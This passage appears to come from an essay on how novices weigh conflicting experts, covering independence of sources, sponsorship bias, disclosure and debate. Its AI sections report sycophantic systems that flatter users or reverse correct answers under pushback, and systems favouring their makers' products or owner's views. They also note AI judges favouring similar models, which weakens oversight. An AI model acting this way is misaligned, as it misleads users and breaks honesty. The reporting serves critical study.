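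Most news reports and websites don't make clear whether their sources are independent. Five articles about a new knee treatment may cite five different doctors who all attended the same conference talk. Even people who know to count only independent opinions can fail to do it, so a novice should write down what each opinion is based on and cross out any that leads back to something already on the list. A later report that says only that "experts agree" shouldn't be added.

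### Agreement between AI systems

Five identical answers from the same AI system amount to little more than one opinion, because they all come from one model with the same training text and the same gaps. Barnett's chicken experts have a similar problem, since they all use the same method. If the model has learned a wrong rule about sales tax, it will probably repeat the mistake each time a user asks.

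Asking an AI system the same question several times is still useful, because these systems usually choose their words partly at random, and one answer may contain a slip that the next doesn't. Taking the most common answer filters out some of these slips, and widely varying answers are a sign that the system is unreliable on that question. But repetition only reveals the model's typical answer, so once that is clear, asking again adds almost nothing.

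AI systems from different developers are more independent than one system asked twice, but less independent than a user might assume from their different names. Developers train them on much of the same public text, and some also use answers from other systems as training data. Systems that search the web may find the same page. A leading question can make their answers even less independent, because each system may give the answer the user seems to want.

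*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 AI models to measure how often they make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four possible answers, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar mistakes. So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. This suggests that the two most accurate models may not give the most independent opinions.

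The value of agreement between two systems depends on how often they make the same errors. In another invented example, two systems each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly.

- If their errors are independent, both are right 64 per cent of the time. Both are wrong 4 per cent of the time, and they choose the same wrong answer in a third of those cases, or about 1.3 per cent of the time. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 64 to 1.3, or about 48 to 1.
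- Suppose instead that both are wrong 12 per cent of the time and choose the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases. They then agree on a wrong answer 7.2 per cent of the time and on the right one 72 per cent of the time. The odds are only 10 to 1.

One system alone gives odds of 4 to 1. A second system still helps, but much less than a user who assumed independence would think. A third and a fourth would help even less if they shared the same errors. Systems that share errors also agree more often, which may reassure the user for the wrong reason.

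Similar errors also affect AI systems that grade other systems. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, another 2025 paper by Shashwat Goel, Joschka Strüber and colleagues, found that AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. Developers have since replaced the models tested in both papers, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems. A user who needs to know how similar two current systems are can test them.

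The shop owner can do this with her 40 settled tax questions, using a test Barnett describes for two students. She looks at the questions one system got right and checks whether the other did better on those than overall. She can also count the questions both got wrong. If each system missed eight questions and their errors were independent, she would expect both to have missed one or two of the same questions. If both missed the same five, she should give their agreement much less weight, especially if they also gave the same wrong answers.

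A better second opinion may come from a source that makes different kinds of mistakes. An accountant who knows the shop may forget a recent rule change, while an AI system may state the rule correctly but misapply it to the shop. If they agree, they are less likely to have made the same mistake than two similar AI systems would be. This holds only if the accountant reached the answer separately, so the owner should ask whether the accountant used an AI system to prepare the advice and, if so, which one.

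## Looking for interests and biases

Experts who form their opinions independently can still lean the same way if they all gain from it. For example, five surgeons who have never met may each earn more when a patient chooses an operation. Goldman's fourth kind of evidence, (D), is about experts' interests and biases.

His rule applies when a novice has excellent evidence that one expert has a distorting interest or bias, no evidence of one in the rival, and no other basis for trusting either of them more. The novice is then justified in trusting the rival more. If the surgeon earns a fee for operating and the physician earns the same whatever the patient decides, a patient who knows nothing else about them should lean towards the physician.

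The condition about other grounds matters when the patient knows the surgeon's track record. If a surgeon judged 18 of her last 20 patients correctly while earning her usual fee, her record already includes any effect the fee had on her judgement, and marking her down for it again would count it twice. The patient should trust her less than her record suggests only if her incentive has since grown, for example because she has just bought a share in the clinic.

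A novice may have no evidence of bias in the rival expert only because they haven't looked for it. *Industry-sponsored economic studies in oncology vs studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations* (Hartmann, Knoth and colleagues, 2003) covers 891 studies of the costs of cancer care, only 288 of which named a sponsor. The rest may have had no sponsor or may not have disclosed one. So the patient should ask the same questions about both doctors. Goldman thinks that information about interests is often among the easiest for a novice to get. Medical journals usually print a statement of funding and conflicts of interest with each article, and in the United States a public register called Open Payments lists what drug and device makers pay to doctors. The patient can also ask each doctor what they would earn from each treatment.

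### Lying and honest distortion

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person loses credibility. Goldman adds that interests can distort even experts' sincere opinions. He gives the example of an expert witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire for one type of lawsuit. Her future income depends on giving strong testimony now, though she may sincerely believe what she says.

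The philosopher Alexander Guerrero distinguishes whether an expert believes what she says from whether it is likely to be true. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* (2017), he lists warning signs that a novice can sometimes find, including testifying for pay (particularly when the testimony conflicts with other things the expert has said), misrepresenting opponents, and refusing to disclose unfavourable results. These signs work best for identifying dishonest experts. A surgeon who sincerely overestimates the benefits of surgery may show none of them, because she gives the same advice to patients, colleagues and her own family. A patient can detect her bias only by comparing her advice with that of people who don't share it.

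Experts can be biased even when they have nothing to gain. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* reviews experiments in which experts made much the same errors as novices. Irrelevant starting figures influenced judges. Physicians, like patients, chose differently depending on whether the same treatment was described as a potential gain or a potential loss. The order in which professional philosophers read moral cases affected how they judged them. Mizrahi concludes that we can't justify relying on experts by saying they lack novices' biases.

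A cardiologist who is swayed by wording still knows far more about hearts than a novice does, so this bias doesn't make experts as inaccurate as novices. One of the studies Mizrahi cites found that non-experts were more prone than experts to favour a particular brand. Biases that affect nearly everyone give the patient no reason to prefer one doctor to the other. But the patient can guard against the effect of wording by asking each doctor how many patients in 100 each treatment helps and how many it doesn't.

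### How a stake changes the value of advice

A stake doesn't make an expert's advice worthless, and its effect depends on which way the advice goes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an unbiased expert endorses 80 of every 100 good drugs and 20 of every 100 bad ones. A colleague with shares in the drug companies endorses 95 of every 100 good drugs and 70 of every 100 bad ones. A novice who starts at even odds should respond to their verdicts as follows:

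| Verdict | Unbiased expert | Chance that the drug is good | Expert with a stake | Chance that the drug is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the drug | 80 ÷ 20 = 4 | 80% | 95 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.4 | 58% |
| Against the drug | 20 ÷ 80 = ¼ | 20% | 5 ÷ 30 = ⅙ | 14% |

The shareholder's endorsement is weak evidence because she endorses most drugs anyway. Her rejection is stronger evidence than the unbiased expert's, at 6 to 1 against the drug compared with 4 to 1, because she seldom rejects a drug that works.

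So Goldman's rule needs a qualification. If the shareholder endorses a drug and the unbiased expert rejects it, the ratios multiply to about one third, assuming the experts' errors are independent, and the drug has a 25 per cent chance of being good. The novice should side with the unbiased expert, as the rule advises. But if the unbiased expert endorses the drug and the shareholder rejects it, the odds are 4 × ⅙, or 2 to 3, and the drug has only a 40 per cent chance. The novice should then side with the shareholder. The rule works when the biased expert's opinion serves her financial interest. In the knee case, a surgeon who earns a fee for operating but recommends exercises deserves particular attention.

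A verdict against interest is strong evidence only if the expert can still tell good drugs from bad ones. If the shareholder endorsed 95 of every 100 good drugs and 90 of every 100 bad ones, she would reject bad drugs only twice as often as good ones. The novice should also check which verdict the expert's interest favors. A surgeon with a long waiting list loses no income when she turns a patient away, and a shareholder in one drug company may gain by rejecting a rival company's drug.

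Novices can't look up these percentages, but they can sometimes find out how often an expert gives the same advice. If half of all drugs are good, the unbiased expert endorses 50 in every 100 and the shareholder more than 80. The patient could ask the surgeon how many of her last 20 patients with this kind of tear she advised to have the operation. If she says 19, her advice to operate tells the patient very little, unless family doctors send her only patients who have already tried exercises.

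### What the oncology study found

Goldman cites a 1999 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* as evidence that interests distort experts' conclusions. He reports that it compared published research on new cancer drugs according to who had paid for it. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, but in only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

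The original article, *Evaluation of Conflict of Interest in Economic Analyses of New Drugs Used in Oncology*, by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, covers 44 studies of whether the drugs were worth their price, not whether they worked. One of the 20 company-funded studies reached an unfavourable conclusion, as did 9 of the 24 funded by non-profit organisations. With numbers this small, two more unfavourable company-funded studies would have raised the company figure from 5 to 15 per cent.

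The gap may have arisen because the analysts favoured their sponsors, consciously or not. Companies may also have paid only for analyses of drugs they expected to look good, or published only the analyses they liked. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the same group of researchers later moderated its conclusions. It compared reports on six new cancer drugs and found that studies from the two kinds of sponsor differed in how they reported their work, especially in how widely their data applied. These differences might partly explain the original result.

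Hartmann and colleagues then examined 150 cancer studies that compared treatments and named their sponsors. The 44 industry-sponsored studies were 1.86 times as likely to reach a positive conclusion about costs as the other 106. They were also 2.56 times as likely to be cost-minimisation analyses, which look for the cheapest among treatments of equal medical benefit. A company that already knows its drug is cheaper has good reason to pay for such a study, and the favourable result may be accurate. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the difference in conclusions.

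These explanations call for different responses from a novice. If analysts bend their results, a favourable company study deserves less belief. If companies mainly study drugs that really are good value, it deserves as much belief as any other study. If a company publishes only its successes, each study may be accurate, but the published studies taken together give a misleading picture. The 5 and 38 per cent figures can't show which explanation is true because, unlike the figures in the worked example, they don't separate good drugs from bad ones.

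Peer review doesn't seem to remove the problem. Hartmann and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how often they appeared in peer-reviewed journals, or in whether the analysts had tested how far their results depended on their assumptions. These signs of quality are therefore unlikely to help a novice tell the groups apart.

### Larger and newer reviews

Later studies are large enough to show that the pattern in the 44 papers was not due to chance. *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) examined 8,192 analyses published between 1976 and 2021, 2,437 of them sponsored by industry. Each estimated the cost of a treatment per extra year of life in good health. After adjustment for other differences between the studies, industry-sponsored analyses had about twice the odds of putting this figure below $50,000, a common threshold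 for good value. Among treatments that cost more than the alternative and worked better, industry-sponsored figures were 33 per cent lower.

The difference is less dramatic before adjustment. The commentary *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis* reports that 78.7 per cent of industry-sponsored analyses fell below $50,000, compared with 65.4 per cent of the others. This difference of 13 percentage points is real but much smaller than the 33 points in the oncology study. Nearly two thirds of the independent analyses also found good value, so a novice who dismissed every favourable company study would often be wrong.

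Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* found that every company-sponsored study concluded that its sponsor's statin was good value compared with the alternatives, including competing statins. A novice can judge this pattern without knowing any medicine. If two companies each claim that their own drug is better value than the other's, for the same patients and at the same prices, at least one of them is wrong. Each company may instead have chosen the patients, doses or prices that suited its own drug, in which case both studies could be accurate but neither would help a doctor choose between the drugs.

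The largest gap between industry-funded and independent studies appears in research on food. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, reviewed 500 studies of how eating meat affects health. They classified each conclusion before they knew who had paid for the study. Of the 63 industry-funded studies, 47 were favourable to meat and one was unfavourable, while 10 per cent of independently funded studies were favourable and 61 per cent were unfavourable. All 16 studies with an author from the industry or an organisation friendly to it were favourable.

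The paper describes studies with any industry tie as 16 times more likely to be favourable, but 16 is a ratio of odds. The percentage of favourable studies was about seven times as high among industry-funded studies as among independently funded ones. Some of the gap may come from the choice of questions. A study that measures the iron in beef will probably favour beef whoever pays for it, while a study of beef and bowel cancer may not.

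Teimouri and colleagues also found that only 33 of the 63 industry-funded studies declared a conflict of interest, so a reader who checked that statement but not the funding statement would have missed the industry funding in nearly half of them. For another 99 of the 500 studies, they could not tell whether there was any industry tie. They also cite earlier research in which industry ties affected the conclusions of studies but not the results. A novice who can't analyse the data may still be able to see that a paper's conclusion is more confident than its results.

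### Whether disclosure helps the person being advised

Disclosure is supposed to let listeners discount biased advice by the right amount. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, tested this with jars of coins. Some participants saw each jar briefly from a distance, estimated how much money it held, and earned more for accurate estimates. They received advice from other participants who could examine the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when they were high. Only some of the estimators learned how their advisers were paid.

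Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a conflict of interest suggested about $20 when the conflict stayed secret and about $24 when the estimators knew about it. The estimators discounted the advice after disclosure, but by less than the advisers had inflated it. They made larger errors and earned less than estimators who knew nothing of the conflict, while their advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel freer to exaggerate after giving a warning, and may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect.

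Knowing about a conflict of interest can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict, but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would suggest they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict, when people decided in private, and when they could change their minds later. A patient who learns about the surgeon's fee during the appointment should therefore go home before deciding.

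Professional readers also have trouble adjusting for funding. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) asked 269 American physicians to read summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding. The physicians were less willing to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial, which was reasonable, but funding reduced their willingness about as much for careful trials as for careless ones. They should have treated industry funding as a reason to examine a trial more closely, rather than as a substitute for examining it.

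These experiments don't show that conflicts should stay secret, because other advisers may avoid a conflict if they know they will have to disclose it. The coin experiment also paired strangers who had no reputation to protect. But a novice shouldn't trust advice more because the adviser disclosed a conflict. It is better to find a second adviser without the conflict.

### When both experts have something to gain

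Guerrero suspects that Goldman and other writers on expertise understate the problem of conflicting interests, but he also thinks that learning about an expert's interests can be less useful than people claim. In the clearest case, an expert makes a claim only because a sponsor pays her to, and the sponsor would want people to believe it whether or not it was true. Guerrero says the novice should then ignore her testimony entirely. Most cases are less clear, because nearly every expert has some interest, if only in prestige, power or spreading their own views. Such interests are not always harmful, since the best way to become famous in a field may be to be right. He adds that people already know that mechanics, lawyers and dentists profit from their own advice, so disclosure often tells them nothing new.

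Guerrero mainly asks whether a novice can rely on an expert at all, but he grants that it may help to know that one expert has more reason to mislead than another. Levy denies that novices can make even this comparison when a dispute has lasted for years. People who doubt climate science may have financial reasons to do so, but they accuse climate scientists of the same thing. Many scientists depend on grants for part of their salary, and most want prestige. Levy adds that so many published findings have failed to replicate that scientists must often care about things other than the truth, such as getting published.

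A common reply is that science rewards people who overturn accepted views. A researcher with strong evidence against human-caused climate change would become famous, so the incentives should favour dissent if dissent were correct. Levy agrees that the reward would be enormous but doubts that many scientists could earn it. No single result could overturn a theory that broad. Overturning it would take years of work, probably in many laboratories, and financial and social pressure would make such a programme hard to start and sustain. Levy claims only that a novice who seriously wonders whom to trust cannot tell whether climate scientists are as compromised as professional doubters.

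Levy's answer weakens the reply but doesn't remove it, because not all dissenters need research grants. Companies that would profit from a different conclusion can pay for their own research. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, a 2023 paper by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, examined forecasts that the oil company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. By the paper's measures, between 63 and 83 per cent of them accurately predicted later warming. Anyone who thinks grant money produced the consensus has to explain why scientists paid by an oil company reached the same conclusion. A critic could object that Oreskes is a long-standing opponent of the industry, but the company's forecasts and the later temperatures are both on record.

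A novice can therefore check whether people who would gain from different answers agree, which is easier than weighing two sets of incentives against each other. Guerrero similarly takes consensus more seriously when the experts in a field don't all have the same incentives. If a surgeon, a physician with a share in an exercise clinic and a salaried doctor at a public hospital all recommend exercises, no single financial motive explains all three opinions. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence if all three worked at the clinic.

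The novice can also ask whether an expert's income depends on reaching a particular conclusion or only on continuing to work. A researcher with a five-year grant to study cartilage earns the same salary this year whether or not the operation turns out to help, while the income of a salesman for the company that makes the surgical instruments depends on the result. The distinction is imperfect, because a researcher whose subject stops looking important may not get another grant.

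### Biases that a whole field shares

Goldman considers a bias that affects a whole discipline or research group more significant than one person's financial interest, partly because a novice is less likely to notice it. If most members of a field share a bias, the novice can't correct for it by asking more of them, so the number of experts who agree (B) is less useful as evidence. Credentials (C) may be less useful too, because the field's examiners and prize committees may have the same bias.

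Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Feminist philosophers of science have argued that a field can miss evidence because it excludes people with certain points of view. In a related example from medicine, the people excluded were patients. From 1977 to 1993, US Food and Drug Administration guidance excluded most women who could become pregnant from early drug trials. A woman who asked five doctors about the right dose of a new drug could have received five honest, confident answers based largely on research in men.

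Goldman's other example is competition between neighbouring fields for funds and recognition. It may lead members of a field to habitually exaggerate how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders, and to apply lower standards to their own results. Researchers in a competing field are well placed to notice this, but they also stand to gain from saying so, and Goldman concedes that a novice will struggle to weigh their accusations.

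The best available check on bias is probably the opinion of someone who understands the methods but doesn't depend on the field. A statistician can judge whether a trial compared similar groups of patients without having a stake in whether surgery or exercise works better. In some countries, the public bodies that decide which treatments to pay for employ such people and publish the reasons for their decisions. These bodies want to save money, so their approval of an expensive treatment is stronger evidence than their rejection of one.

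### How AI systems come to favour the user's view

An AI system may have no interests of its own, but other parties' interests can influence its answers. Developers and advertisers want people to buy their products, and a government may want some subjects avoided. Developers also train systems partly on people's ratings, which rewards answers that users like. Unlike the surgeon's fee, which always favours operations, this influence has no fixed direction, because a system trained to please will favour whatever the user seems to believe.

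*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, traced sycophancy partly to the human ratings used in training. People were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Its tests before the release had looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

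Two studies from 2025 suggest the problem was not confined to that update. *SycEval*, by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, challenged three systems' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The systems changed a right answer to a wrong one in about 15 per cent of cases, and a wrong answer to a right one in about 44 per cent. So a user who objects and gets a new answer can't assume it is better or worse. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 systems endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. Participants in their experiments rated flattering answers as better and trusted the system more afterwards. Developers have since replaced the systems in both studies, but they still have to decide how much weight to give ratings from people who like agreement.

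The earlier calculation shows how much weight a user should give such a system's answers. Suppose the shop owner tells an AI system that she hopes a new van is tax-deductible, and the system says yes for 95 of every 100 deductible purchases and 60 of every 100 others. A yes is then only about 1.6 times as likely if the van is deductible as if it isn't, while a no is 8 times as likely if it isn't. Suppose that when she asks without revealing her hopes, the system says yes for 90 of every 100 deductible purchases and 15 of every 100 others. A yes is now 6 times as likely if the van is deductible. Although she can't change the surgeon's fee, she can remove much of this bias by changing how she asks.

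### Makers, advertisers and governments

An AI system's answers about its own maker may be biased, like a salesman's comments on his employer. *DarkBench*, a 2025 paper by Esben Kran and colleagues, tested 14 systems from five companies with 660 prompts, including some that invited them to compare their maker's products with rival ones. It concluded that some systems favoured their developers' products. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering questions on disputed subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They could see this only because Grok displayed its searches. The company said it had changed the system's instructions.

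Advertising is harder to notice inside a chatbot's answer. In an experiment by Brian Jay Tang and colleagues, 179 people used chatbots, some of which worked personalised product advertisements into their replies. Participants struggled to detect the advertisements and preferred replies that contained hidden ones. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT and promised that they would not influence its answers. A user cannot check this directly, because they cannot see the answer they would have got without advertisers.

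Political limits on an AI system's answers are sometimes obvious. In January 2025, Promptfoo, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems, put 1,360 questions on subjects sensitive in China to the Chinese system DeepSeek-R1, which refused to answer about 85 per cent of them. Users who get a refusal know to look elsewhere, but an answer that leaves something out is more likely to mislead them. Later that year the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that DeepSeek's systems repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American systems it compared them with. That body has an interest in the result because the US competes with China over AI, but users can put the same questions to systems from both countries and compare the answers.

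AI systems can also treat political views unequally without any government's involvement. Anthropic tested this in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) by sending 1,350 pairs of requests with opposite political slants, such as requests for the best case for each side of a dispute. A system counted as even-handed if it gave both requests similar care. The scores were 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 95 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 89 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. One of Anthropic's own models did the scoring, which is a reason for caution, though a company rigging the test would probably have put itself first. The test measures equal treatment, not accuracy, so a system could score well by being equally wrong about both sides.

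### Tests a user can run

The same method of opposite requests works for several kinds of influence. Some tests catch much more than others:

| Possible influence | What the user can try | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own opinion | Ask the same question twice in separate conversations, leaning a different way each time | Guesses the system makes from saved information about the user |
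| The developer's products | Describe the products without their names, then ask again with the names | Products that the system recognises from the description |
| Advertisers | Compare the answer with one from a system that carries no advertisements | Differences that exist for other reasons |
| Governments or political views | Ask for the best case for each side, and ask systems from different countries | Omissions that all the systems share |

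Sycophancy is the bias a user can test for most reliably, because the user controls its cause. With any memory of earlier conversations turned off, the shop owner can ask the system each of her 40 settled tax questions twice, saying first that she believes the expense is deductible and then that she believes it isn't. Suppose 30 answers stay the same and 10 change to match what she said. On those 10, the system has only repeated her opinion, so its agreement has a ratio of 1. She can then check how many of the 30 stable answers were right, since a stable answer can still be wrong.

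For a new question, she can do the same and use the answer only if it is the same for both versions. If the answer changes, she should ask again without stating an opinion, and ask the system to name the rule it relies on. She can then look up the rule on the tax office's website, which doesn't depend on what she hoped to hear.

Tests for commercial influence are less conclusive. If a system recommends its maker's accounting software by name but chooses a rival's when given only the features and prices, its maker's interest is a likely explanation. But the recommendation may reflect something the description left out, such as a reputation for good customer service. If two competing systems each recommend their own maker's software, the owner can disregard both recommendations, as with the companies that each found their own statin to be good value. If one recommends the rival's product, that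 is better evidence, for the same reason that the patient should listen to a surgeon who advises against an operation.

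## Judging how each expert argues

After checking records, certificates, colleagues' opinions and fees, the patient may still be unable to choose between the surgeon and the physician. They can then consider the reasons each doctor gives, which are Goldman's first kind of evidence, (A). But novices often hear no reasons. Goldman notes that an expert may state only a conclusion, or defend it at conferences and in journals that novices don't follow, while newspapers leave out most of the detail. So the patient may have to ask for the reasons, for example by having each doctor explain their advice in a letter and then reply to the other's letter.

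### Direct and indirect support

Goldman describes two ways in which hearing an argument can justify a novice's belief. In one, direct argumentative justification, the hearer gains good reason to believe the premises and to think that they strongly support the conclusion. Suppose both doctors agree that nobody can drive for six weeks after the operation, and the patient drives a taxi. The patient can work out without medical knowledge that an operation in the busy season would cost a lot in lost fares. But most of the premises about whether the operation will help are esoteric, so the patient can't check them and doesn't know what other evidence might count against them.

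In indirect argumentative justification, the hearer judges how the experts argue and infers that one of them probably knows more. Goldman calls this an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the best explanation of what one has observed. The patient notices that the physician handled the exchange better, decides that greater knowledge best explains this, and concludes that the physician's advice is more likely to be right. Either inference can go wrong, because the physician may have done better only because he enjoys arguing, and a better-informed doctor can still be wrong about a particular knee.

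Goldman thinks a novice should look for dialectical superiority. He imagines a dispute in which one expert offers an apparent rebuttal whenever her rival presents evidence, while the rival never rebuts any of hers. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are true or whether the unrebutted evidence is good, but can see which expert had answers. Goldman thinks having them is a reasonable, though inconclusive, sign that she has more information about the subject or better methods of using it. He stresses that dialectical superiority means more than skill in debate.

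Goldman considers quickness and smoothness much weaker signs. An expert who answers at once may have already thought the objection through, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression without knowing more. A slow answer is also ambiguous, because a careful expert may want to look something up. Whether an expert eventually answers an objection is therefore better evidence than how long the answer takes.

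### Scoring an exchange

A novice can turn Goldman's idea into a procedure:

1. Get both experts' cases in writing, at about the same length and before either has seen the other's. Then ask each to reply.
2. Reduce each case to a list of single points in plain words. This removes most of the effect of confident or elegant writing.
3. Beside each point, note whether the rival disputed it, accepted it or ignored it. A reply that changes the subject counts as ignoring it.
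4. Check every statement that a layperson can check, including statements about the novice's own situation.
5. Send each expert the points they ignored and ask for an answer, since they may only have run out of time or space.

In the knee case, suppose that the letters and first replies produce this list:

| Point | The other doctor's reply | What the patient can check |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon: exercises have already failed | None | The patient went to only two of ten sessions |
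| Surgeon: the tear will not heal by itself | Agrees, but says that many people with such tears have no pain | Nothing |
| Physician: in trials, exercises relieved pain as well as surgery did | Says the trials left out knees that lock, as this one does | The knee has never locked |
| Physician: the operation makes arthritis more likely later | None | Nothing |
| Physician: the operation will still be possible in six months | Agrees | Nothing further, because the doctors agree |

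So far each doctor has ignored one point, so a simple count gives a draw. The checks change that, because the patient has hardly tried the exercises and the surgeon's answer about the trials depends on a mistake about the patient's knee. The surgeon may have misread the notes, so the patient tells her that the knee has never locked and asks again.

Suppose the surgeon replies that arthritis is a risk only when a surgeon removes a large piece of cartilage, and that she plans to remove a small one. The physician accepts this, and adds that two sessions are too few to show that exercises have failed. He has now dealt with all her points, but she hasn't answered his main one, because she gives no other reason for setting the trials aside. His agreement that the tear won't heal doesn't count against him, because an expert loses nothing by accepting a true statement. A novice who counted concessions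 as defeats would favour the more stubborn expert.

The patient can also reason directly from the last row, without deciding which doctor knows more. If the operation will still be available in six months, trying the exercises means some more months of pain but doesn't rule out surgery.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often experts who are wrong still answer every point. Suppose that a doctor who is right about a knee leaves an important point unanswered in 20 of every 100 such exchanges, and a doctor who is wrong does so in 50. All the figures in this example are invented. The chance that the surgeon leaves a point unanswered and the physician doesn't is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if the physician is right, and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if the surgeon is right. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a patient who first thought the two equally likely to be right should now think the physician is 80 per cent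 likely to be right.

### When the experts have prepared

According to Goldman, the legal scholar Scott Brewer points out that an expert's demeanour, or how they come across, is an especially untrustworthy guide where people pay high prices for it. This happened in ancient Greece, when the sophists taught persuasive speaking for a fee, and it happens now in legal systems where each side hires its own witnesses. Lawyers in these systems have a strong incentive to choose experts whom a jury will find convincing. Brewer concludes that judges and jurors who choose between scientific experts by their credentials, reputation and demeanour are choosing arbitrarily.

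Guerrero's work suggests that the problem extends well beyond courts. He thinks philosophers have focused too much on speakers who aim to inform, such as a stranger giving directions. In what he calls strategic expertise contexts, the listener knows that the expert may have different interests. A salesman wants a sale, and a doctor whose patient did badly may want the patient to accept that it was nobody's fault. Guerrero observes that such speakers can pursue their aims using only carefully chosen true statements. A list of each expert's points and replies would not expose the omissions unless the rival expert knew what had been left out and mentioned it.

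Levy, drawing on Guerrero, argues that dialectical superiority separates people who know an issue well and argue smoothly from people who know little about it or argue badly, but doesn't separate real experts from advocates who have studied the issue in order to win. He expects well-prepared debaters to outperform experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. He suspects that the public dispute about climate change has lasted partly because both sides seem to have good arguments and replies.

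Goldman excludes mere debating skill, but a novice can't do so in practice, because an irrelevant rebuttal may sound just as technical as a good one. Coaching also makes the test less informative. If coached experts who are right leave a point unanswered in 10 of every 100 exchanges and coached experts who are wrong do so in 12, the ratio in the knee calculation falls from 4 to about 1.2. If coaching alone determines who answers every point, the ratio is 1, and the exchange gives the novice no reason to trust the better performer more or less. A novice who doesn't know about the coaching will mistake the performance for evidence.

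How well the test works depends on how practiced the experts are. The patient's two doctors had little reason to expect this exchange and probably haven't rehearsed against each other. A witness who testifies every month, or a campaigner who has debated the same subject for ten years, has heard most of the objections before. When judging such people, a novice should give almost no weight to how many objections they answer.

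Statements that a layperson can check are still useful, because coaching can't make a false statement true. If an advocate says an official report reached a certain conclusion, the novice can read the report's summary. The novice can also see whether the advocate keeps repeating a claim after being corrected with a source anyone can read. Written exchanges help too, because they give a researcher who responds slowly in live debate time to find the answer. But when both sides quote accurately and answer each other fully, a novice can learn little more from watching them argue.

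### How jurors judge testimony they can't follow

Jurors face Goldman's problem when they must choose between hired experts and can't look anything up. In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel showed mock jurors a video of a trial in which a worker blamed his illness on industrial chemicals. They varied the credentials of the worker's expert and the difficulty of his testimony. Stronger credentials made the expert more persuasive when his testimony was difficult, but made no clear difference when it was simple. The jurors seem to have judged the arguments when they could follow them and relied on credentials when they couldn't.

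Technical language can make an audience stop assessing the argument. This is a sensible way to cope, but it means that an expert with impressive credentials and a weak case may gain by being hard to understand. A novice can ask the expert to make the same point in plain words. If the expert can't or won't, the novice should set the point aside instead of giving the expert credit for it.

Jurors also miss faults in arguments they understand. Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nunez (2009) gave 248 people eligible for jury service a written summary of a child abuse trial, in which a defence expert described a study he had run on how suggestible witnesses are. Some versions of the study were sound. One had no control group to compare results against, and others had a confounding factor or an experimenter who could have influenced the results. The readers rated the sound study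 above the one without a control group, but not above the versions with the other faults. Readers may therefore notice when a comparison is missing but not when a comparison is unfair.

A rival expert could point out such faults, which is why Goldman's test needs two sides. But some American courts let forensic experts describe similarities between prints or shell casings while excluding testimony about how likely samples that similar are to come from different sources. *Up to the Courts* reports that critics say this can mislead jurors, who usually lack the experience to spot a method's limits and give expert conclusions too much weight when they hear nothing concrete about possible error. A novice outside court can ask both experts how often their method gives a wrong answer.

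### Experiments on judging debates

Mock trials rarely have a known right answer, so they can't show how often listeners choose the right side. AI safety researchers have run experiments that can. They want to know how a person could supervise an AI system that knows more than the person does, which puts the supervisor in the position of a novice. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges, on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

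Julian Michael and colleagues tested a version of this with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges answered questions about a long story they couldn't read. Debaters who had read it argued for opposite answers and could show the judges short quotations from it. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was right half the time. Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies.

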